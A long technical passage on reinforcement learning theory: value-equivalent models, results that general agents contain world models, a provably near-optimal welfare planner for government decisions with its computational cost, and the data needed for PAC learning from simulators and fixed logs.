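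Researchers call two models value-equivalent if they give the same values. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a maze in which only the exit gives a reward. The optimal value of a cell is γᵈ, where d is the number of steps to the exit. A model can mix up cells at the same distance from the exit without changing any values. Some successful systems are designed to learn models of this kind. One is MuZero, a game-playing program whose internal states need not correspond to positions on the board, as long as they predict rewards and values well.

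Such a model is accurate only for the rewards and policies it was made for. If someone moves the exit of the maze, two cells that were interchangeable may now have very different values. If the owner buys a stock of spare motors, the difference between a burnt motor and a broken gearbox starts to matter. A bound on the maximum error η is a much stricter requirement, but a model that meets it remains usable when the reward changes.

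Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, go further and drop the model of the process. They study AI agents that write programs for machine-learning tasks, where running a single candidate can take hours. Some of these agents have a language model predict how each run would go, then keep the program with the better predicted result. If a run has H stages and the prediction errs by at most ε_sim in total variation at each stage, the expected score can be off by as much as Hε_sim, plus any error in judging the final state. H is not squared here because the score, which is at most 1, comes only at the end. A predictor that predicts the score directly from the program has a single error, ε_w, which is not multiplied by the number of stages.

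This does not prove that direct prediction is better, because nothing ensures that ε_w is smaller than Hε_sim. Their more general result is that a simulated run adds no evidence, because it is computed from the same task description and code that the direct predictor sees. No choice based on the run can therefore beat the best choice that those inputs allow. Simulation can still help a predictor that would not otherwise make that best choice.

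A model fitted to everything in a record can mislead a planner about the outcome that matters. For example, suppose program 1 succeeds with probability 0.8 and program 2 with probability 0.3. Each run also writes ten log entries unrelated to success, and each entry is positive with probability 0.1 for program 1 and 0.9 for program 2. If the model has only one adjustable probability per program, the best fit to the complete record is 0.16 for program 1 and 0.85 for program 2, because the log entries outnumber the result ten to one. A planner using this model always picks the worse program. A model with a separate probability for success would avoid the mistake, but every practical model has limited capacity, and the usual training objective gives no special weight to the outcomes that the decision depends on.

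Lee and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 5,000 pairs of programs with known results. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models. The training and test pairs came from the same 26 tasks. When neither program in a pair had appeared in training, the model's accuracy was 71.5%. Each of these comparisons is a one-off choice, but in a sequence of decisions, the long-run reward of an action depends on the policy followed afterwards. A direct predictor of that reward therefore has to be trained for a particular policy, whereas a world model can be used to evaluate any policy.

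### From competent behaviour back to a model

The simulation lemma shows that an accurate model is enough for a good policy. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a certain kind of agent, an accurate model is also necessary.

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is given a goal. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach state A, then take action b, then return to A", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent is competent at depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − λ) times the best achievable chance. (Richens and colleagues write δ for λ, but their δ measures a shortfall in performance, not the failure probability of a PAC guarantee.) The agent must act deterministically and observe the state fully. The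 process must have finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities must not change over time, and every state must be reachable from every other.

Under these assumptions, the agent's choices determine an estimate p̂ of every transition probability p, with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − λ)))

for n > 1. The proof is a procedure for extracting the estimate. Suppose a workshop can rebuild broken machines, so that every state stays reachable. Someone then offers the agent a choice between two goals: run a worn machine 100 times and have it break at most r times, or run it 100 times and have it break more than r times. Each goal begins with a different action, so the agent's first move shows which it considers more likely to succeed. If the true breakdown rate is 0.2, the chance of at most 19 breakdowns is 46% and the chance of at most 20 is 56%. A perfect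 agent therefore switches from "more than r" to "at most r" exactly at r = 20, which reveals a rate close to 0.2. An agent with λ = 0.3 may choose either goal at r = 19 and r = 20, where the chances are close, but it has to choose correctly everywhere else. Its switch still falls between 19 and 21.

The guaranteed accuracy improves slowly with depth. For a rate of 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.06 at n = 101 and 0.019 at n = 1,001. To lower it to 0.005, the agent must be competent at goals with about 14,000 sub-goals. For very good agents, the error is smaller than this formula suggests. When λ is small and n is large, it is of the order of λ/√n + 1/n.

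For rare events, the bound allows large relative errors. If an accident has a probability of one in a thousand, the permitted error at n = 1,001 and λ = 0.1 is 0.0015, which is larger than the probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's definition of competence while behaving as though the accident could not happen. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that at any finite depth there can be unlikely transitions that the agent need not learn.

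They also tested the procedure on agents that did not meet the competence assumption. In a random process with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals but did well on average. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This suggests that the result does not require good performance on every goal, at least in small processes.

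### Extensions to random policies, hidden states and values

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. For agents that randomize their actions, a similar bound of order 1/√n holds if λ is below ½. The proof cannot go beyond ½ because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two mutually exclusive goals always has at least half the best chance of success, and its choices carry no information about p.

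Cifuentes also obtains more accurate estimates from simpler goals. For example, a deterministic agent can choose between seeing a worn machine break on the first run and seeing it survive s runs in a row. If the machine breaks on each run with probability 0.2, a perfect agent chooses survival up to s = 7 and breakdown from s = 8. This one switch shows that the probability is between 0.188 and 0.204. With longer sequences of both breakdowns and survivals, the error falls in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n.

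The theorem also holds if the agent sees the state only partly or not at all, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent can achieve them with the best possible probability by moving at random, without ever noticing that it has succeeded. Its only informed decision is the first one, when it compares the chances of the two goals. Cifuentes notes that the result fails for goals stated in terms of what the agent observes, and that a penalty for slowness might also invalidate it. The extension therefore gives little reason to expect that an agent pursuing goals it can observe has an accurate model of hidden states.

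Letcher and colleagues start from an agent's values instead of its choices. Many learning algorithms estimate Q-values, the expected discounted reward from taking a given action now and following a given policy afterwards. The Bellman equation expresses each Q-value as an average over next states, weighted by their transition probabilities. If the rewards and Q-values are known, this is a linear equation whose unknowns are the transition probabilities. For example, if running a worn machine can lead to three next states, there are two unknowns, because the three probabilities add up to 1, but the Q-value gives only one equation. Each further goal with its own reward adds an equation. In general, a random process with finitely many states needs as many goals as states, except in special cases where the equations repeat each other, while a deterministic process usually needs just one goal.

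Errors in the Q-values carry over to the extracted model to a degree that depends on how different the goals are. In the most favourable case, each state has its own goal, which gives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and all the goals share a single policy. If the errors in an action's Q-values add up to at most 0.01 over all goals, the extracted distribution is within 0.02 of the true one in total variation. In an experiment on a simulated two-jointed robot arm, four goals were enough to extract an accurate model. Policies trained only inside that model were nearly optimal on three goals that were new to the agent, such as reaching a particular speed. The method has not been tried on very large finite processes, and the theory does not cover hidden states.

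### Is a world model necessary?

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". Their result depends on the agent being general, meaning that it has to succeed at a whole family of long goals. They also prove that an agent which is optimal only for immediate outcomes reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. A policy for a single reward, however far-sighted, may reveal little more. For example, the careful policy is optimal at γ = 0.9 for every breakdown rate above 0.035, so a person who sees an optimal owner service worn machines learns only that the rate is not below that figure. Letcher and colleagues prove that, with one reward and at least four states, some processes cannot be identified even from the Q-values of all policies at all discount factors.

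The theorems show that someone can reconstruct p from an agent's answers, but not that the agent predicts anything when it acts, and Richens and colleagues don't claim that it does. They do suggest that people could improve safety by extracting a model from a capable agent and checking the agent's plans against it. However, the error bound depends on λ and n, so anyone doing this would first need evidence of how competent the agent is. The extracted model may also miss the rare accidents that such a check is meant to catch, and the theorems exclude irreversible harm because they assume that every state stays reachable.

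A PAC guarantee for one fixed reward does not require an explicit model. Letcher and colleagues point to delayed Q-learning, an algorithm that stores only Q-values and still meets a PAC bound comparable to those of model-based methods. It gives users a near-optimal policy for the reward they specified, but no way to calculate that policy's value under a different reward.

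## The accuracy condition for probably approximately aligned policies

*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* applies planning with a world model to a whole society. Berdoz and Wattenhofer imagine an AI system that chooses actions such as tax rates and levels of public spending, using a model p̂ to predict their effects. They prove that a PAC guarantee for such a system is possible if the KL divergence KL(p‖p̂) is below a certain limit. Their proof fully specifies a planner, so readers can calculate how much computation a single decision would take.

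### From individual utilities to social welfare

The society has N members. A state describes the circumstances of all of them and of their environment, and each member i assigns it a utility u_i(s) between U_min and U_max. The range of utilities is ΔU = U_max − U_min. Social welfare in a state is a power mean of the utilities:

W_q(s) = [(u₁(s)^q + … + u_N(s)^q)/N]^(1/q)

The exponent q determines how much weight the worse-off receive. With q = 1, welfare is the ordinary average, as utilitarians propose. As q approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, known as Nash welfare, and as q approaches −∞, it becomes the utility of the worst-off person. Suppose one state gives three people utilities of 1, 4 and 4, and another gives each of them 2.7. The first state has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.7. The second has the higher geometric mean, 2.7 compared with 2.52, and the higher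 minimum, 2.7 compared with 1.

The available values of q depend on how far utilities can be compared between people. Berdoz and Wattenhofer use a classification from social choice theory. It assumes that the method for combining people's utilities works for any set of utilities, ranks two states only by the utilities in those two states, respects unanimous preferences and treats everyone alike. If people's utilities are not comparable at all, no such method exists, by Arrow's impossibility theorem. If a gain of one unit means the same for everyone but absolute levels are not comparable, only the average remains. If levels are comparable but gains are not, the choice is between the minimum and the maximum. Other values of q require statements such as "Bob is twice as satisfied as Alice" to make sense.

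The reward for an action is the expected welfare of the state it leads to, and the value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of these rewards. Values therefore have a range of ΔU/(1 − γ). Berdoz and Wattenhofer call an agent aligned if and only if it always takes actions that maximise this sum. They assume that the society's members and their preferences stay the same over time, since otherwise the sum would have no fixed meaning.

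### The condition on the model

A policy π is probably approximately aligned (PAA), with parameters δ and ε, if for any given state s the inequality

V(π, s) ≥ V*(s) − ε

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the familiar near-optimality condition, with social welfare as the reward. The paper's Theorem 2 states that a PAA policy exists for every ε > 0 and every δ from 0 up to 1 if, for every state and action,

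KL(p‖p̂) < ε²(1 − γ)⁶/(8ΔU²)

The theorem allows infinitely many states but only finitely many actions, and it excludes q = ±∞. It also guarantees that the policy is "computable", which in the paper means that the number of simulator calls and the number of people to consult do not depend on the number of states. The authors call a policy "efficient" only if these numbers grow at most polynomially as the tolerances shrink, and they do not claim that theirs is efficient.

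The sixth power of 1 − γ makes the limit very small. If ε is a tenth of the range of values, then ε = 0.1 × ΔU/(1 − γ), ΔU cancels, and the limit becomes 0.00125 × (1 − γ)⁴. The limit is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ at γ = 0.9 and 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ at γ = 0.99. If decisions are yearly, these values of γ give effective horizons of ten years and a hundred years.

For the worn machine that breaks with probability 0.2 when run, the first limit requires the model's value for that probability to be between about 0.1998 and 0.2002. The second allows an error of only about two in a million.

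The limit also depends on how often the system decides. If a government keeps the ten-year effective horizon but makes decisions monthly, 1/(1 − γ) is 120 and the limit is 6.0 × 10⁻¹² per month. KL divergences add up over successive steps, so the total over twelve months can be at most 7.2 × 10⁻¹¹. This yearly total is about 1,700 times stricter than the limit for yearly decisions for the same society and horizon.

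KL divergences also add up over independent parts of a state. If the circumstances of ten million people changed independently, and the model were equally accurate about each person, a total limit of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ would allow 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁴ per person. Average welfare is much less sensitive to the model's errors than this per-person limit suggests. If each person's utility depends only on their own circumstances, the one-step error in the average is no larger than the average of the individual errors. The condition does not reflect this, because it concerns the probabilities of complete states.

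### A planner that samples possible futures

Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a PAA policy exists by constructing one. They adapt sparse sampling, an algorithm that Kearns, Mansour and Ng designed for processes with too many states to list (*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, 2001). The algorithm needs only a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state and a reward.

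To choose an action, the algorithm simulates each action C times from the current state. It repeats this from every resulting state until the tree of possible futures reaches depth H. It then assigns a value of 0 to the states at the bottom and works back up. The estimated value of an action is its reward plus γ times the average value of the C states it led to, and the value of a state is that of its best action. The algorithm takes the action with the highest estimated value in the current state, and builds a new tree when it reaches the next state.

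The tree may contain only a tiny fraction of what could happen. If an action can lead to a billion different states, a thousand samples are too few to estimate the probability of each, but by Hoeffding's inequality they are enough to estimate the average value of the next state to within about 4% of the range of possible values with 95% confidence. The planner uses only this average, so C does not have to grow with the number of states.

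Increasing the depth H adds much more computation. With |A| actions, the number of simulated states is of the order of (|A|C)ᴴ, and H has to grow roughly in proportion to the effective horizon, so the computation grows exponentially with the horizon. The usual methods of solving a Markov decision process need only modestly more computation as the horizon grows, but they have to go through every state.

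Berdoz and Wattenhofer's planner differs in two ways. Its simulator is the model p̂, which may be wrong, and nobody knows the reward of an action in advance. The planner therefore draws another K next states for each action and asks a random group of n people, the assessors, to rate them. At height h in the tree, its estimate of an action's value is

Q̂ₕ(s, a) = (average rated welfare of K sampled next states) + γ × (average of V̂ₕ₋₁ over C sampled next states)

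where V̂ₕ₋₁ is the highest estimate among the actions available in the sampled state, one level further down.

### From errors in the estimates to lost welfare

The proof first bounds the error in these estimates, which has three sources.

The assessors may not be representative of the society. For the ordinary average, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for sampling without replacement bounds the resulting error. This version is tighter than the usual one because the error vanishes when the sample includes everyone. Berdoz and Wattenhofer extend the inequality to other power means, but the bound then depends heavily on U_min and U_max. With the geometric mean, for example, one person with a utility close to zero can pull down the aggregate welfare, and a sample may miss that person. For the minimum, a sample of n people from a society of N can miss the worst-off person with probability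 as high as 1 − n/N, so a sample of 95% of the population can still fail 5% of the time. This is why the theorem excludes q = ±∞.

The model also gives wrong probabilities for the next state. Let d be the largest KL divergence, over all states and actions, between the true and modeled next-state distributions. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality to show that this error changes the expected welfare of the next state by at most 2ΔU√(d/2), and its expected future value by at most 1/(1 − γ) times that bound.

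Finally, the planner replaces expectations under p̂ by averages over K and C samples. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the resulting errors with high probability.

These errors occur at every level of the tree. An error one level down reaches the level above multiplied by γ, so the total is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the error of one level. Stopping at depth H adds up to γᴴΔU/(1 − γ). (Strictly, this last figure assumes that U_min is 0, but a higher U_min would shift all the estimates equally and leave the choice of action unchanged.) The model's share of the error in an estimated action value is at most

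√(2d) ΔU/(1 − γ)²

A further lemma bounds the value lost through errors in estimated action values. If every estimate is within α of the true optimal value, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2α worse than the best action, as in the earlier choice among candidate rules. The planner can lose this much at every step, so its total loss is at most 2α/(1 − γ). Kearns and colleagues use nearly the same lemma and credit a similar result to Singh and Yee.

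Multiplying the model's share of the error by 2/(1 − γ) gives a loss of √(8d) ΔU/(1 − γ)³. Requiring this loss to be below ε and solving for d gives the condition of Theorem 2. The other errors must fit within the rest of ε.

The lemma's condition is often much stricter than necessary. At γ = 0.9, if the owner acts optimally afterwards, servicing a worn machine is worth 7.63 and running it 6.49. With a good machine, running is worth 8.47 and servicing 7.63. A planner whose estimates are all within 0.42 of the true values therefore always picks the right action and loses nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the lemma requires estimates within 0.05, because it must also cover processes in which the actions are much closer in value and a small loss occurs at every step.

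### What the failure probability covers

In Theorem 3, which gives the planner's parameters, δ accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative group of assessors or unrepresentative samples from the model. It does not account for the chance that the model is too inaccurate, because the theorem assumes that the model meets the accuracy condition. If the model violates the condition, the theorem does not apply, and δ no longer bounds the probability of failure. Someone who has inferred from data, with 95% confidence, that the model is accurate enough has to add the remaining 5% to δ.

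The proof of Theorem 3 also seems to skip a step. It shows that the first k decisions in a run are all sound with high probability, and concludes that the policy's value is near-optimal with the same probability. But the value is an average over all possible runs. Suppose that the first action can lead to a million equally likely states, and that the planner's estimates fail, independently, in 1% of them. A single run then has a 99% chance of avoiding the states where the estimates fail, but the policy's value almost certainly includes about 10,000 such states. The gap matters little in practice. With the numbers in the next example, closing it adds at most 0.05 to a tolerance of 1.

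Corollary 4 avoids the problem by counting the planner's failures as part of the policy's value. Each failure lowers that value by at most ΔU/(1 − γ), so sufficiently rare failures hardly lower the average. The resulting policy is "approximately aligned", meaning it satisfies the PAA definition with δ = 0. The planner can still choose bad actions, but ε now includes the resulting loss of value. Kearns and colleagues state their guarantee in the same form, for all states simultaneously.

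### The cost of one decision

As an example of Theorem 3, let utilities run from 0 to 1, let welfare be their ordinary average, and let there be two actions. With γ = 0.9, values have a range of 10, and the tolerance is again a tenth of this, so ε = 1. Let δ = 0.05 and let the model be perfect, so d = 0.

The tolerance determines β, the accuracy required of each estimate. The lemma on action values and the accumulation of errors over levels each contribute a factor of 1/(1 − γ), so the errors within one level may add up to at most (1 − γ)²ε/2, or 0.005. The proof divides this equally among four sources of error (the assessors, the two kinds of samples and the limited depth), which leaves β = 0.00125 for each. There is also a small deduction that depends on k, the number of future decisions that must all be sound, but it is negligible at k = 100.

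| Quantity | Prescribed value |
|---|---|
| Depth of the tree, H | 64 |
| States to rate per action at each node, K | 7.4 × 10⁸ |
| Branches per action at each node, C | 6.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| Simulator calls per decision | about 10⁷⁰⁹ |
| Assessors in a society of ten million | 9.93 million |

The depth H is the number of steps needed for γᴴ to fall below 0.00125. Estimating a single average with this accuracy and 95% confidence takes about 1.2 million samples, and K is about 630 times that because all the estimates in an enormous tree have to be accurate at once. C is γ²/(1 − γ)², or 81, times K, since future values have a wider range than the welfare of a single state. Each node has two actions with C branches each, or about 1.2 × 10¹¹ branches in total, and the number of calls is that total raised to the power H.

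The prescribed poll covers 99.3% of the population (99.5% if k is 40 instead of 100). The share would be lower in a larger society, since the required number never exceeds 2K, or about 1.5 billion people. For a society of eight billion, it is about 1.25 billion. When the poll has to cover nearly everybody, it would be simpler to include everybody, which removes the assessors' error altogether and even makes q = ±∞ possible. The number of ratings is a much bigger difficulty than the number of people, because each assessor has to rate K states for each action at every node, which comes to more than 10⁷⁰⁰ states per decision. Any practical version would have to predict people's ratings instead of asking for them.

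An imperfect model requires even more calls. If d is a quarter of its limit, the model's error uses up half the tolerance, because the loss depends on the square root of d. The remaining errors then have to be half as large, and the number of calls rises to about 10⁸³⁵. As d approaches the limit, the number of calls tends to infinity. Corollary 4 also requires more calls than Theorem 3. With a perfect model, its parameters imply more than 10⁷⁴⁵ calls.

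For the same process with known rewards, the parameters of Kearns and colleagues already give a tree with around 10⁸⁷⁰ nodes, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer's additions are not the cause of these numbers. Kearns and colleagues suggest some ways to reduce the computation. Estimates deep in the tree have less influence on the decision, so the planner can use fewer samples there, which reduces the running time to about its square root. It can also merge identical states at the same depth, which keeps the tree small if only a few states are reachable, as with the machine. If every action has only one possible outcome, each needs only one sample, and the tree has on the order of 2⁶⁴ nodes, or about 2 × 10¹⁹.

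These savings depend on the process. Kearns and colleagues also prove that no planner with access only to a simulator can avoid exponential growth in general. Their example is a tree of two-way choices with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. The planner has no clue to where the reward is, so it has to search leaf by leaf.

Suppose we change this example so that the leaf, once reached, gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. At γ = 0.9 and a depth of 20, finding it is worth 1.22 from the top of the tree. To lose at most 1 on average, a planner has to find the leaf with a probability of at least 18%, which takes nearly 190,000 simulator calls in total. That is far fewer than 10⁷⁰⁹, so a much better planner may exist for this horizon. At γ = 0.99, the corresponding tolerance is 10. With a depth of 220, the leaf is worth 10.96 and the planner has to find it at least 8.7% of the time, which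 takes more than 10⁶⁵ calls. For horizons of this length, a planner needs information about the structure of the process beyond what a simulator provides, however clever its algorithm.

### A looser condition on the model

The condition in Theorem 2 is sufficient but not necessary. An alternative is to plan near-optimally inside p̂ and use the simulation lemma to bound the loss in the real process. The following derivation uses the planner from *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* but does not appear in that paper.

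The simulation lemma needs a small change, because the reward now depends on the next state and the model therefore also misjudges today's reward. Write W(s′) for the welfare of the next state. For a fixed policy with real value V and modelled value V̂, and for the action it takes in s,

V(s) − V̂(s) = Σ p(s′)[W(s′) + γV(s′)] − Σ p̂(s′)[W(s′) + γV̂(s′)]

If the policy randomises, both sides are averages over its actions. The quantity W + γV has a range of ΔU + γΔU/(1 − γ), which equals ΔU/(1 − γ). An error of η in total variation distance can therefore shift its expected value by at most ηΔU/(1 − γ). As before, the gaps from tomorrow onwards contribute at most γD, where D is the largest gap from any state. Solving for D gives

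D ≤ ηΔU/(1 − γ)²

If a policy is within ε′ of optimal in the model, its value in the real process is at most 2D + ε′ below the best achievable, by the earlier argument for optimised policies.

Such a policy exists for every ε′ > 0. In a society whose true transition probabilities are given by p̂, the model has no error, so Corollary 4 applies with d = 0. The planner is the same as before because it draws samples only from p̂. If it draws new samples and new assessors for every decision, its choices in each state have fixed probabilities, as the simulation lemma requires.

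Finally, Pinsker's inequality gives η ≤ √(d/2), so 2D is at most √(2d) ΔU/(1 − γ)². This leaves room for some positive ε′ whenever

KL(p‖p̂) < ε²(1 − γ)⁴/(2ΔU²)

for every state and action. This limit is 4/(1 − γ)² times as large as the one in Theorem 2. The table compares the two for a tolerance of a tenth of the range of values. The last column shows by how much a model may misjudge a breakdown rate of 0.2.

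| Condition | γ | KL limit | Permitted error in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2 | 0.9 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0002 |
| Simulation lemma | 0.9 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.004 |
| Theorem 2 | 0.99 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.000002 |
| Simulation lemma | 0.99 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0004 |

The limits differ by a factor of 400 at γ = 0.9 and 40,000 at γ = 0.99. Part of the difference comes from the lemma that bounds the model's effect on an expected value. The lemma multiplies the range by twice the total variation distance, although multiplying by the distance alone is enough. Removing the unnecessary factor of 2 raises the KL limit by a factor of 4.

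The rest comes from the lemma on action values. That lemma allows any errors in the estimates, including errors that cause a different planning mistake at each step. It therefore multiplies the model's error by another 1/(1 − γ), although that error has already accumulated over the horizon once. But the errors from p̂ are consistent with each other, since they all come from the same incorrect model. The simulation lemma directly compares a whole policy's value under p̂ with its value under the true transition probabilities, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) appears only twice. The planner's sampling errors do change from one decision to the next, so they may still require the lemma on action values.

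The looser condition does not reduce the number of simulator calls, because the planner is unchanged and the earlier figure already assumed a perfect model. It does allow some models that Theorem 2 rules out. With a KL divergence of 0.001, for example, a model might put the breakdown rate at about 0.18 instead of 0.2. At γ = 0.9, Theorem 2 then guarantees a policy only for tolerances above 89, which is meaningless when values have a range of 10. The looser condition allows any tolerance above 4.5, which is still a weak guarantee but excludes the worst policies.

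Even the looser condition is not necessary. In the earlier example of the burnt motor and the broken gearbox, the KL divergence is infinite, yet a planner that relies on the model loses nothing. Both conditions must also hold in states that no sensible policy would reach.

### Berdoz and Wattenhofer's own doubts

Berdoz and Wattenhofer consider it unlikely that policies such as their planner's could be a primary tool for social decisions. For small ε, the planner needs many simulator calls and a highly accurate model. They suggest that a more efficient planner might need fewer calls, but it would still need the same accuracy. In most realistic settings, the state of knowledge determines how accurate p̂ is, which limits how small a tolerance anyone can guarantee. At worst, the planner would maximise what they call "a dubious approximation of social welfare".

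They also point out that measuring the KL divergence exactly requires knowing p, and anyone who knew p would not need p̂. They suggest using a conservative estimate of the model's accuracy instead, but the proof does not include a method for obtaining one.

Another doubt is that the assessors have to observe and evaluate entire states of society, including the circumstances of people they have never met. The theory also treats preferences as fixed, but a tax or education policy may change what people want, especially over a longer horizon. Berdoz and Wattenhofer say it is unclear how to model changing preferences, let alone include them in the analysis. They also leave open which comparisons between people's utilities are legitimate, as a philosophical question that arises for any system based on human feedback.

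Because of these difficulties, they propose a weaker guarantee. It drops near-optimality and requires only that each action keep the expected best achievable future welfare above a chosen floor.

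## How much data the condition takes and whether it can be checked

The most favourable case for learning a near-optimal policy is a finite process that the learner can restart at will and explore without doing harm. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, determined the cost in that case. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs on the order of

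SAH³/ε²

episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier work had already proved that no algorithm can manage with fewer in the worst case. The rate covers processes whose transition probabilities change from one step of the episode to the next, so there are SAH separate distributions to learn about.

### A process with a million states

Suppose twenty yes-or-no features describe a state, which gives 2²⁰ or about a million states. With ten actions, 100 steps and a tolerance of 1% of the maximum value (ε = 1), the rate comes to about 10¹³ episodes. A simulator that completes a million episodes per second would take four months to run them, and each additional feature doubles the time. Nobody could collect that many episodes from a real society, because a society can't be restarted.

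The logarithmic factors are large in this example. With δ = 0.05, the fifth power of a logarithm in Zhang and colleagues' theorem is about 2.4 billion. They have therefore proved only that about 10²² episodes are enough, while the lower bound is on the order of 10¹³. The number actually needed is probably closer to the lower bound, since large powers of logarithms often come from the method of proof.

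Steier's survey gives the same rate, but Steier also credits UCB-VI, a 2017 algorithm, with achieving it. According to Zhang and colleagues' comparison, UCB-VI does so only for very small tolerances, because its bound has a second term of order S²AH³/ε. In the example, this term is about 10¹⁹, a million times the main one. The best earlier guarantee in the comparison comes to about 10¹⁵ episodes.

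A learner can find a near-optimal policy without an accurate model of the whole process. The 10¹³ episodes contain about 10¹⁵ steps, and a complete model has S²AH entries, also about 10¹⁵. The learner sees roughly one transition per entry, far too few to estimate each probability. It can still succeed because it needs only the average value of the next state, as in sparse sampling. It needs more data if it has to explore before anyone specifies the reward, because the data must then support near-optimal planning for any reward. Steier reports a lower bound of order S²AH²/ε² for this task, or 10¹⁷ episodes in the example.

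### Processes without structure

The rate SAH³/ε² does not apply if the learner cannot see the state. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, prove that the amount of data needed can then grow exponentially with the horizon.

In one example, the process is in either a good or a bad state at each of H steps, and the two look identical. At each step, one of the A actions keeps a good process good, and any other action makes it bad for the rest of the episode. The only reward comes at the end, and it is 1 with probability ½ + ε if every action was right and with probability ½ otherwise. The learner therefore has to treat each of the Aᴴ possible action sequences as a separate option, only one of which has the higher chance of reward. To find that sequence with probability at least 2/3, it needs more than about Aᴴ/(72ε²) episodes. With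 ten actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.01, that is 1.4 × 10²² episodes, although the process has only 40 hidden states.

If the learner could see those states, it would need at most ten attempts to find the right action at each of the first 19 steps. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1.2 million further episodes would then be enough to identify the last action with 95% confidence. But visible states help only if the learner can return to them. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, S is itself on the order of Aᴴ.

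### Assumptions that lower the cost

All guarantees that need less data assume something about the process. Krishnamurthy and colleagues start with two natural assumptions, that the learner uses only policies that react to the current observation alone and that it has a list of candidate value functions that includes the optimal one. They show that neither assumption is enough alone, since the slot-machine example can satisfy either.

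Their algorithm needs both, in the stronger form that the optimal value of each action depends only on the current observation. It also requires deterministic transitions. It discards candidates whose predictions for one step conflict with the rewards and their own predictions for the next step. It needs on the order of MA²H⁶/ε³ episodes, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidates, where M is the number of hidden states per step. This number does not depend on how many observations are possible. For a process the size of the slot-machine example, it is still about 10¹⁶ before multiplying by the logarithm. The algorithm also has to go through all the candidates one by one.

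Steier's survey lists other assumptions and their costs.

| Assumption | Episodes, up to logarithms | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Finite process | SAH³/ε² | The learner can identify every state |
| Linear structure | d³H⁴/ε² | d known features determine rewards and expected next values by a linear formula |
| Hidden blocks | Polynomial in m, A and H, times 1/ε² | Each observation reveals which of m hidden states produced it |
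| Low rank | Polynomial in r and H, times 1/ε² | The transition probabilities factor through r features, which the learner has to discover |

Linear structure removes the number of states from the rate, but it doesn't always reduce the number of episodes needed. In the million-state example, 20 features require 8 × 10¹¹ episodes, about a thirteenth of the number needed without the assumption. With 200 features, for instance 20 for each action, the number rises to 8 × 10¹⁴, more than is needed when every state is treated separately. The break-even point is 47 features.

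Many results for larger classes of value functions also assume Bellman completeness. A class is complete if, whenever one of its functions is used to estimate the values at the next step, the current reward plus the expected value of the best next action is also a function in the class. Without completeness, a program that fits values backwards from the last step has to replace each result with the nearest function in the class, and the errors accumulate. A larger class is more likely to contain the optimal value function, but it is not necessarily closer to complete, because it must also contain the result computed from each added function.

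The most general condition in the survey is a finite Bellman–Eluder dimension. This number limits how often two candidate functions can agree on everything seen so far but differ clearly on the next observation. A finite dimension is not sufficient by itself, although Steier calls it the broadest sufficient condition for learning with value functions. A class with a single function has dimension zero because it contains no other function to disagree with, but that function may be wrong.

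### Learning from a fixed log

Governments and hospitals mostly have logs of past decisions and little freedom to experiment. The amount of data the known guarantees require then grows with the concentrability coefficient C*, which Steier uses to measure coverage. C* is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, between how often the optimal policy would visit a state and take an action there and how often the log contains that combination. Suppose the optimal policy services every worn machine, the owner in the log serviced 2% of them, and worn machines are equally common under both. The ratio for servicing a worn machine is then 50, so C* is at least 50.

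If the log contains no servicing, as in the earlier example, C* is infinite. Two worlds could differ only in what servicing does to a worn machine, restoring it in one and ruining it in the other. The log would look the same in both, so the learner's output would have the same distribution. At γ = 0.9, starting from a worn machine, no policy is within 2 of the optimum in both worlds, even if it chooses at random between running and servicing. For a tolerance of 2, any learner therefore fails with a probability of at least one half in one of the worlds, however long the log is.

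The usual method for incomplete logs is pessimism. The planner subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each action, and the penalty is larger when there are fewer records of that action. This protects it from choosing an action that looks good only because of a few lucky records. The guarantee still depends on C*, and any pessimistic method favours actions with more records, whether or not they are safe. Suppose the owner has plenty of data on running machines but few records of servicing them, and the penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality with 95% confidence. With fewer than 52 records of servicing a worn machine, the planner will run the machine until it breaks, even if every recorded service was a success. It would need fewer records to choose servicing if the penalty took account of the lack of variation in them.

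Good coverage may not be enough either. Li considers learners that search a set of policies without using value functions. In one example, a single data distribution would cover all the policies' visits well, yet the number of samples the learner needs grows exponentially with the horizon, even if it has a simulator. Methods with suitable value functions can use such coverage.

Logs also leave out some of the reasons for past decisions. An experienced owner may service the machines that sound bad but not record the sound. The serviced machines may then break more often than the others, so a learner may treat servicing as harmful. Steier describes a form of sensitivity analysis for this problem. The user sets a limit on the influence of the unrecorded factor and gets a range of possible values for a policy. More records of the same kind can narrow the range only as far as that limit allows.

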